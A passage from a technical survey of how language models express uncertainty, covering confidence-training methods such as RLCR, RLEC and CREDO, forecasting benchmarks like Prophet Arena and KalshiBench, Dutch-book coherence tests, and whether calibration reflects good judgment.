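He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions. The prompt instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was at least a target level, and otherwise to reply "I am not sure". On eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Correctness-only training, training with a fixed penalty and the earlier attempt at explicit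 targets produced models that hardly responded to the target.

The model's accuracy of 81% was short of the 90% target. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was at least 90%, its accuracy would have been above 90%, because many answers would have had a higher chance than that. The shortfall was greatest on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the smaller model fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, almost the same as after correctness-only training.

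The study also compared RLEC with RLCR, using an outside program to apply the target to RLCR's stated confidence. An answer scored *y* − *t* and an abstention scored zero. The study averaged these scores over targets from 0% to 90%. This is a fair basis for comparison because the average score over all possible targets is half of RLCR's own reward.

| | Smaller model (4B), RLCR | Smaller model (4B), RLEC | Larger model (30B), RLCR | Larger model (30B), RLEC |
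|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 57.4% | 57.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Average shortfall from the target | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Average score | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

(These figures pool all the questions, so large shortfalls on the small sets of obscure facts have little effect.)

RLEC came closer to the targets at both model sizes, but RLCR earned more points with the smaller model. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Both methods scored below zero on the version of SimpleQA at both sizes, so never answering would have scored higher.

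RLEC allows finer control than RLCR. On competition maths problems, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of one percentage point, and it kept rising up to 95%, although the highest target in training was 90%. RLCR's stated confidence was always a multiple of 10%, so changing the threshold from 81% to 89% would make no difference. But RLCR gives users a number they can inspect, while RLEC shows only whether the model would answer at one target.

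The results for RLEC are rates over whole sets of questions, so they don't show whether a model that declines a question at 50% also declines it at 90%. Moon found that small models often fail to do this. RLEC's decisions could follow the target on average and still be inconsistent on individual questions.

### Costs to accuracy and transfer to new subjects

Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under RLCR's reward is also the most accurate one, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 32.8%. Three other teams also ran RLCR in 2026 studies that tested their own methods: Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*), Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*), and Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*).

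The table compares correctness-only training with RLCR. All the models were trained on maths problems. Each cell gives the correctness-only result first, then the RLCR result.

| | Accuracy on maths | ECE on maths | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | not tested |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.23 |
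| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

RLCR lowered ECE in every comparison. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 7.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and small losses were most common. The large drop on the AIME is therefore not typical, even within the study by Ma, Wen and colleagues, where RLCR did better than correctness-only training on three of the five maths sets. Training on one subject reduces overconfidence on others but doesn't remove it, as RLCR's ECE on other subjects was still between 0.20 and 0.31.

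Ma, Wen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, making right responses more common also raises its average confidence. They argue that this makes calibration worse if the model is overconfident. But their proof treats accuracy as fixed while confidence rises. Suppose a model gives a right response with 95% confidence half the time and a wrong one with 85% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 40 points. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 91%, so the gap shrinks to 31 points. The observed losses may have another cause, such as noise from adding a second goal to the reward.

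Their own method rewards the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence for being close to a blend of two figures: whether this response was right and the share of the group's responses that were right. In their tests, accuracy averaged 60.8%, over four points higher than with RLCR, and ECE was slightly lower, at 0.13. When Fan and colleagues ran the method, its accuracy of 72.2% was again higher than RLCR's, but its ECE of 0.22 was worse.

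The confidence reward may explain the poor ECE. It uses the absolute difference between confidence and the blended target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is 70% likely to be right and the target is simply whether it was right, stating 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Using the group's share of right answers reduces this incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it.

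### Why trained models still state so few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, before this training, three open-weight models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that how often a model already states a confidence value limits how strongly training can push it to state that value more or less often. A model that almost never writes "30%" therefore gets little chance to learn when to do so.

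During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell, but its AUROC on the training problems did not rise. The trained model's confidence also adjusted poorly to difficulty. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. RLCR still did better than correctness-only training, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73 on eight maths sets.

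Their remedy is to first teach the model to state a wider range of confidence values, through supervised fine-tuning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 or 0). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target value. It learns to state confidence from all of them but learns reasoning only from those that are right. Adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

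### Training a token probability as the confidence

Fan and colleagues stopped asking the model to write a number. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary, *H* and *L*. After the model has given its answer and analysed its uncertainty, the program reads the probabilities of these tokens and computes

$$c = \frac{p(H)}{p(H)+p(L)}$$

This resembles P(True), except that the tokens have no meaning until training gives them one. The program adjusts the model directly to reduce the squared difference between *c* and a blended target like that of Ma, Wen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the written analysis. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on which number the model samples.

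In tests on maths and programming, Qwen3-8B was more accurate and better calibrated when trained with CREDO than with correctness-only training, RLCR or the method of Ma, Wen and colleagues. The CREDO models were also better calibrated when trained on one subject and tested on the other. The table shows each model's accuracy on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, and how many different confidence thresholds a user could set.

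| | Maths, most confident half | Maths, thresholds | Programming, most confident half | Programming, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only training | 92.7% | 21 | 79.7% | 17 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 15 | 80.9% | 12 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 372 | 88.5% | 932 |

CREDO's higher accuracy explains part of its lead, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually have fewer among its most confident answers.

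Like Merdjanovska and colleagues, Fan and colleagues replaced the written confidence of models trained with other methods with averages weighted by token probability. On maths, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 for the model trained only for correctness, without any retraining, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 for the RLCR model. As in the HotpotQA experiment, the model trained only for correctness had kept much of its ability to rank its answers, but its written confidence did not reflect this. The weighted averages were still less well calibrated than CREDO's scores, so a model also needs training or a later correction to put its confidence on the right scale.

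A user can't read CREDO's confidence from the text of a reply. The developer has to display it or provide the token probabilities.

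## What do forecasting tests show about the three measures?

When a model is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the remaining 30% is doubt about its own knowledge, because the answer is fixed. When it gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance, some of the doubt comes from randomness in the weather itself. Levy (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. The uncertainty in rolling a fair die is aleatoric, since nobody can do better than give a six a one-in-six chance.

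A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended, so forecasting tests its judgment when it can't recall the answer. A perfect model would have a Brier score of zero on a quiz, but future events can be unpredictable, and the best possible expected score on fair coin tosses is 0.25. Researchers therefore compare models with simple baselines. One is the base rate, the share of questions that turn out "yes". If that share is 40%, forecasting 40% every time scores 0.24. Another baseline is the price on a prediction market.

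### Token probabilities and stated forecasts

In forecasting, the token probability is the probability the model assigns to "yes" after a question such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" The stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes, and the decision is a trade based on the forecast. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024), a study of forecasting how conversations will end, calls the first two "implicit" and "direct" forecasts. Few studies compare them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes that earlier work typically used only the stated confidence.

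*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the live forecasting test Prophet Arena, provides the most informative comparison for strong models. Five models stated a probability for each outcome of 100 events. They also answered each question "yes" or "no" ten times, and the study used the share of "yes" answers as a substitute for the token probability of "yes".

| | Brier score, stated | Brier score, share of "yes" | ECE, stated | ECE, share of "yes" |
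|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.036 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.129 |

For all five models, the stated forecasts had much better Brier scores than the shares of "yes" answers, which did little better than forecasting 50% every time. Models that always give their best guess would produce this result. If an event has a 30% chance of happening and a model answers "no" on every run, its share of "yes" answers is zero. Used as a forecast, that share has an expected Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a stated forecast of 30%.

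*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities, but only in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from the forecasting site Metaculus before and after seeing a news item. A forecast counted as a match if it moved in the same direction as the human forecasters' combined prediction. The best model matched on 35.3% of 1,613 pairs of questions and news items with stated confidence, and on 34.4% with token probability. The match rate was higher with stated confidence for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point.

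Even that small lead is hard to interpret, because the study ignored changes of less than five points in token probability but counted every change in the stated number. It also averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so a confident "no" could score as high as a confident "yes".

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, combined token probabilities with stated confidence by averaging the percentages that GPT-4o might write, weighted by their token probabilities. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched the news and corrected its forecasts using past events, so the weighting may have contributed little to the improvement. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) warns that a model may give "10%" a higher probability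 than "11%" simply because people write it more often.

Forecasts from base models are rarer still. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), another benchmark, reports token-based forecasts from the base and instruction-tuned versions of two OLMo models. Instruction tuning reduced the error from 0.82 to 0.38 for one model and from 0.44 to 0.41 for the other, whereas post-training usually worsens calibration on quiz questions. But the first base model got only 21% of yes-or-no questions right, far fewer than random guessing would, so it may not have been able to handle the format.

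The scoring is also doubtful. It compares the model's confidence with a target based on human forecasts. Under the published formula, that target never exceeds 73%, even when the human forecasters were certain and right. An average error of 0.82 would be possible only if the forecasters had nearly always been confidently wrong, so the study may have used a different formula. We still don't know, then, whether base models' good calibration on quiz questions extends to future events.

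### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The published results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" has a separate yes-or-no market for each possible winner, and the 1,367 events had 72,136 markets. Every model received the same news sources and current market prices, then stated a probability for each market. The researchers left out forecasts made in the last three hours before an event ended, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

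A program then bet one dollar on each market. A Yes contract with a price of *q* dollars pays one dollar if the event happens, so a dollar buys 1/*q* contracts. If the model gives the event a probability *p*, and a No contract costs 1 − *q*, the expected payouts are

$$\text{Yes: } \frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{No: } \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The program bought whichever contract had the higher expected payout, so it bought Yes whenever *p* was above *q*. The average return is the average payout per dollar, so a return of 1 means breaking even. Unlike the models in the study by Pal and colleagues, these models did not choose the bets. The returns therefore measure how useful the stated forecasts would be to a trader, not whether a model acts on its own forecasts.

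The table shows some of the results. The ranks, in brackets, cover 23 models and the market price.

| | Brier score | ECE | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |
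| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (20) | 0.060 (13) | 0.805 (24) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

A different model ranked first on each measure. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, o3 the lowest calibration error and Claude Opus 4.1 the highest return. Every model lost money on average, and the differences in return are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for average return is 0.889 to 1.075 for Opus 4.1 and 0.901 to 0.985 for GPT-5. Returns vary widely because a few unlikely wins have a large effect. For example, a winning contract bought at 2 cents pays 50 dollars for each dollar spent.

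The researchers also adjusted the returns for risk with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain or loss by its standard deviation. On this measure o3 came first and Opus 4.1 fell to 14th. But the ratio is misleading when every model loses money. If two models have the same average loss, the one with more variable returns ranks higher, because its loss is divided by a larger standard deviation.

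### Why a worse forecast can earn more

The rankings could differ even with unlimited data, because the betting rule depends only on whether a forecast is above or below the market price. Suppose the price is 50% and the true chance of the event is 60%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Contract bought | Expected return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | No | 0.80 |
| 55% | 0.2425 | Yes | 1.20 |
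| 95% | 0.3625 | Yes | 1.20 |

The forecasts of 55% and 95% lead to buying the same contract and earning the same amount, although the second is far too confident. The 95% forecast also leads to higher earnings than the 45% forecast, which is much closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the price.

The overconfident forecast would lose money under the logarithmic goal that Pal and colleagues used, which implies that bettors should divide their money between Yes and No in proportion to their own probabilities. With a forecast of 95%, each dollar becomes $1.90 if the event happens and 10 cents if it doesn't. Over many such bets, the bettor's money would shrink by about 41% per bet. With a forecast of 55%, it would grow by about 1.5% per bet. Trading results therefore reveal overconfidence only if the size of the bet depends on the forecast.

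### What the market price contributes

The models in Prophet Arena saw the market price before they made their forecasts, so their scores partly reflect the judgment of human traders. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how much that judgment contributes in *Forecasting Future Language*. They had GPT-5.1 forecast whether companies would mention particular words in calls with investors, the subject of 856 markets on Kalshi.

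| Information given to GPT-5.1 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.264 |
| News and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| News, transcript and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone, without the model | 0.140 |

With the final prompt, GPT-5.1 had a lower ECE than the market (0.051 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score. Its forecasts matched the observed frequencies more closely but were worse at separating words that came up from those that didn't. A blend of 70% market price and 30% model forecast had a Brier score of 0.139, barely better than the price alone.

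Models may add more to market forecasts when an event is still far off. In Prophet Arena, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market well before the events, but the market overtook them as the events approached.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and reported much worse calibration. Five models answered 300 Kalshi questions that closed after 1 October 2025, without seeing market prices. They answered "yes" or "no" and then gave a number from 0 to 100, which the prompt defined as confidence that the answer was "yes".

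| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Events that happened, confidence above 90% | Right answers, confidence above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 37.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 46.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 33.7% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 30.8% | 85.3% |

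Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident, that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate (0.24) and that extended reasoning made calibration worse. The last two columns cast doubt on much of this. If a model states a 95% chance of "yes", it should answer "yes", so the two columns should be about equal. For GPT-5.2 they are 33.7% and 72.3%, and it stated a number below 50% for only one question. It had probably often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer instead of the chance of "yes".

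If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and the event doesn't happen, its squared error should be 0.0025. If the scorer reads the 95% as a forecast of "yes", the error would be 0.9025, and a correct answer would count as a serious mistake. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek show the same mismatch, so their Brier scores and ECE are probably too high as well.

GPT-5.2 still looks overconfident under the more plausible reading. Its answers with more than 90% confidence had an average confidence of 95.9%, but 72.3% of them were right. That gap is about 24 points, while Nel reports 62, so the results for GPT-5.2 are weak evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

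### Results from 2026

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no news or prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, their Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, slightly but clearly worse than the older Opus 4.1 at 0.183.

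Some of the newer models were trained on data from after June 2025, as late as January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They may therefore have seen some of the outcomes, which makes their failure to improve more surprising. The test was not live, allowed no research and included no model newer than Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 forecast when they can search for information. Its scores also can't be compared directly with those from Prophet Arena, which used different questions and gave models more information.

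### Dutch books

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, but forecasts can also contradict one another. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow in one conversation and a 50% chance of a dry day in another. Those forecasts imply a fair price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor could sell the model both tickets for $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever the weather.

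A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution could produce all of them. Forecasts that allow no Dutch book are called coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

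$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. *M<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The formula finds the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of at most one dollar. In the rain example, the bettor stakes 50 cents against each event and gains 5 cents either way. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single forecast. In the example, moving both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, removes the contradiction.

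Each of the test's 100 cases was one stock on one date in late 2025. A model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, without its name, and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which form 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. In one case, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave 81.67% to a return in either of them. That probability should have been the sum of the other two, 78.33%, and a bettor could use the difference to guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

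Of the 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gpt-oss-120b was the most coherent. Its forecasts allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 19.9 cents, so correcting its forecasts would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

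gpt-oss-120b became less coherent when the researchers added irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of these notes increased the guaranteed profit, and the worst increased it about tenfold. The largest effects came from an expression of optimism and from a guess of about 70% that the person admitted was uninformed. If such a guess pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%.

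Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because gpt-oss-120b answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt. Coherence within a single reply therefore doesn't show that a model would give coherent forecasts to people who ask related questions separately.

### Calibrated forecasts that contradict each other

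Good calibration doesn't rule out a Dutch book. The table shows invented forecasts for 80 days, with the chances of rain and of a dry day given in separate conversations.

| Number of days | Forecast of rain | Forecast of a dry day | Days on which it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 10 |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 14 |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 10 |

It rained on 24 of the 40 days with a 60% forecast of rain, and on 16 of the 40 days with a 40% forecast. The forecasts of dry days were equally accurate, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero for both sets of forecasts. But on half the days, the forecasts of rain and of no rain add up to 120% or 80%, so a bettor could make a guaranteed 20 cents by trading one ticket of each kind. A calibration test would not detect this because it groups forecasts by probability and never compares the two forecasts for the same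 day.

Asking a model separately for the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no" can also improve its forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues did this with five models. They subtracted the "no" probability from 100% and averaged the result with the "yes" probability, which lowered the ECE of four of the models.

### Training on resolved events

Once an event is over, developers can use its outcome to train a model, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that this produced more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts than prompting or combining several samples. The trained model also beat a much larger 235-billion-parameter model, both on Metaculus questions and on questions created for the study.

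*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports similar gains for two models with 14 billion parameters. On 2,300 test questions, both made more accurate forecasts than their original versions and control models trained on randomized labels. The gains came partly from bolder forecasts. For Phi-4, the share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome (0% or 100%) rose from 21% to 35.7%, but the share that missed by more than about 71 points also rose, from 7.3% to 8.9%.

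Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If a model correctly gives a six a one-in-six chance and the die lands on six, the reward for that roll favours a higher forecast. Such errors cancel out only over many questions. Levy tested the effect of this noise on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One small model was trained on the correct answers and another on simulated coin tosses, which turned an answer of 60 into 100 with a probability of 60% and into 0 otherwise. The first model was about 75% accurate, while the second averaged about 65%, slightly below a model rewarded only for using the right format.

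Levy therefore used market prices as the target instead of outcomes. After training on 512 Polymarket questions with news summaries, Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had an average cross-entropy of 0.31 to 0.42 against the market prices, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (lower is better). The small models learned to predict market prices better than Claude did, but this doesn't show that they forecast events better. They also relied heavily on the summaries. When one summary wrongly reported that a ceasefire had already ended, a trained model gave that event a probability of 100%, compared with less than 1% in the market.

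When Levy trained models on real outcomes, they ended up forecasting 50% for every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the training method weakens this result. The training used GRPO and divided rewards by their standard deviation, a step that also stopped models from learning explicit confidence targets. Other forecasters trained on outcomes have succeeded, which suggests that the failure came from Levy's set-up rather than from a limit on what models can learn from outcomes.

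## Which kind of calibration, if any, is evidence of good judgment?

Calibration isn't the same as good judgment, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still contradict itself from one conversation to the next. Good judgment here means forming a reasonable view from incomplete evidence and choosing well based on that view, which includes knowing when to look for more evidence and when to defer to someone who knows more.

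### What judgment involves

Psychologists study much of this ability as wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. Some of these problems involve values with no common scale, such as money and relationships in a family quarrel. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything the person has seen before.

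People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as medical risk scores. These often conflict, so people also need metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. Johnson and colleagues say people use it to find missing information, choose between conflicting approaches, and check whether the result makes sense.

One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague. The cardiologist has to notice that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms, ask the colleague, consider whether the colleague's knowledge applies to this unusual patient, and then accept the advice. If she had said she was 40% confident in her own diagnosis, that number would have reflected only the first of these steps.

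Johnson and colleagues say that existing tests of metacognition focus on whether confidence is calibrated. The methods are precise enough to use on animals, and researchers can use them to separate how well someone answers from how well they judge their answers. But the tests mostly involve well-defined laboratory tasks. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed social dilemmas instead and having raters score the reasoning. The article is an opinion piece, and its claim that better metacognition would make AI more reliable and safer rests largely on an analogy with people.

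### A calibrated doctor who can't choose whom to treat

An invented example shows how little calibration requires. Two doctors assess the same 100 patients, 30 of whom have a disease. Doctor A gives every patient a 30% chance of having it, which is the base rate. Doctor B examines the patients, then gives 40 of them a 60% chance and the other 60 a 10% chance. Of the 40, 24 have the disease, and of the 60, 6 do, so both doctors are perfectly calibrated.

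Suppose treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm and leaving an ill one untreated does 4. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 20%. Doctor A treats everyone, and Doctor B treats only the higher-risk group.

| | Patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Ill patients missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Doctor B | 40 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

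If the hospital has only 40 courses of treatment, Doctor A has to hand them out at random and reaches 12 of the 30 ill patients on average. Doctor B reaches 24.

Doctor A's figure has some value, because a doctor who wrongly gave every patient a 5% chance would treat nobody and do 120 units of harm. But choosing between patients requires discrimination, which Doctor A's probabilities lack. Their AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.79 for Doctor B's. Any of the three measures of a language model's uncertainty can have the same weakness, so a low calibration error is weak evidence of good judgment whichever measure it comes from.

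### Decision calibration

Most calibration tests of language models check only how often the chosen answer is right. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start instead from the decisions that people will base on a prediction. Predictions are decision-calibrated for a given set of decisions if they correctly predict the average loss from making those decisions:

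$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y},\,\delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,\,\delta(\hat{p}(X)))\bigr]$$

*X* is the information the model has about a patient, *p̂*(*X*) is its list of probabilities for the possible conditions, *δ* is a rule that turns those probabilities into an action, and *ℓ* is the resulting loss. *Y*, on the right, is the patient's true condition, and *Ŷ*, on the left, is an imaginary condition that occurs exactly as often as the model predicts. The left side is therefore the loss a doctor who trusts the model would expect, and the right side is the actual loss.

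Suppose a model uses photographs of skin to estimate that each patient in a group has a 70% chance of a mole, 25% of a wart and 5% of melanoma. In fact, 70% have moles, 5% have warts and 25% have melanoma. The model's top answer is right 70% of the time, so its confidence in that answer is calibrated. Now suppose a biopsy counts as a loss of 1 unit and an undetected melanoma as a loss of 10. A doctor who trusts the model skips the biopsy, expecting to lose 0.5 units per patient, but the actual loss averages 2.5 units.

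Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration rules out this kind of surprise. If the set of decisions includes the doctor's own, the doctor knows the average loss in advance. The doctor also does at least as well by trusting the probabilities as by following a rule designed for any other losses in the set. Both guarantees apply only to averages over patients.

Another of their theorems shows that ordinary confidence calibration gives these guarantees only to someone choosing between the model's top answer and "I don't know". A low ECE on quiz questions is therefore relevant to abstention, but it doesn't show that the model's other probabilities are safe to act on. Calibration is more informative for forecasts of yes-or-no events, because one calibrated probability describes both outcomes.

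The data needed to calibrate a model for every possible decision grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues show that it grows much more slowly if people choose among a limited number of actions. Their correction improved decisions on photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this approach, called decision calibration, is computationally inefficient even though it needs only a manageable amount of data.

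Doctor A passes this stricter test too. Doctor A expects 0.7 units of harm per patient from treating everyone, and the actual harm matches. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between decision rules that use the same predictions, so Doctor A can pass even though an examination would have produced better predictions. Zhao and colleagues note that a model that makes the same prediction for everybody is easy to certify as calibrated but has no practical use.

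Decision calibration also requires a list of actions and losses in advance. Much of the cardiologist's judgment lay in thinking to call the colleague, an action that might not have been on anyone's list.

### Token probabilities as evidence of judgment

If Doctor A's problem is poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, token probabilities are a strong candidate for evidence of good judgment, because they often contain the most information about which answers are right. In Kumaran's tests of models without extended reasoning, they generally ranked answers better than stated confidence did. They also still ranked answers fairly well after Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness.

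The usual objection to treating calibrated token probabilities as evidence of good judgment is that they measure how likely a piece of text is or, after reward training, how likely the model is to take an action. Developers also hide these probabilities in the strongest commercial models, which limits who can check them but doesn't change what a check would show.

A more basic problem is that token probabilities can contain information the model doesn't use. A blood test may predict a disease very well, but the doctor who reads the result exercises the judgment. Similarly, if an outside program reads a model's token probabilities and withholds the doubtful answers, the program and its designer are making the good choices. Kumaran's steering experiment suggests that Gemma 4 does use some of this information when it decides whether to abstain. Without that kind of evidence, token probabilities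 show what information a model could use to make a judgment, but they don't show how well it judges.

### Is stated confidence only a manner of speaking?

People can at least use stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users, and other programs that act on a model's output, see only the text. A stated number can also follow deliberation, which made it much better for ranking answers in Podolak and Verma's experiment.

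Developers can train a model to sound more or less sure without improving its judgment. They do this by accident when the reward model gives higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence. They could also do it on purpose by teaching a model that is right 70% of the time to attach "70%" to every answer.

This objection is much stronger against calibration than against discrimination. A manner of speaking can set the average level of confidence, but a model needs some information about which answers are right to give them higher numbers than wrong ones. That information may be shallow, such as a learned rule that it usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, but people rely on similar cues to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The best evidence against the objection is therefore a model whose stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well on subjects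 outside its confidence training. Wu, Liu and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they trained a model on maths and tested it on obscure facts, although its stated confidence remained far too high.

Developers seldom give users such evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of tests, but no report included a calibration score.

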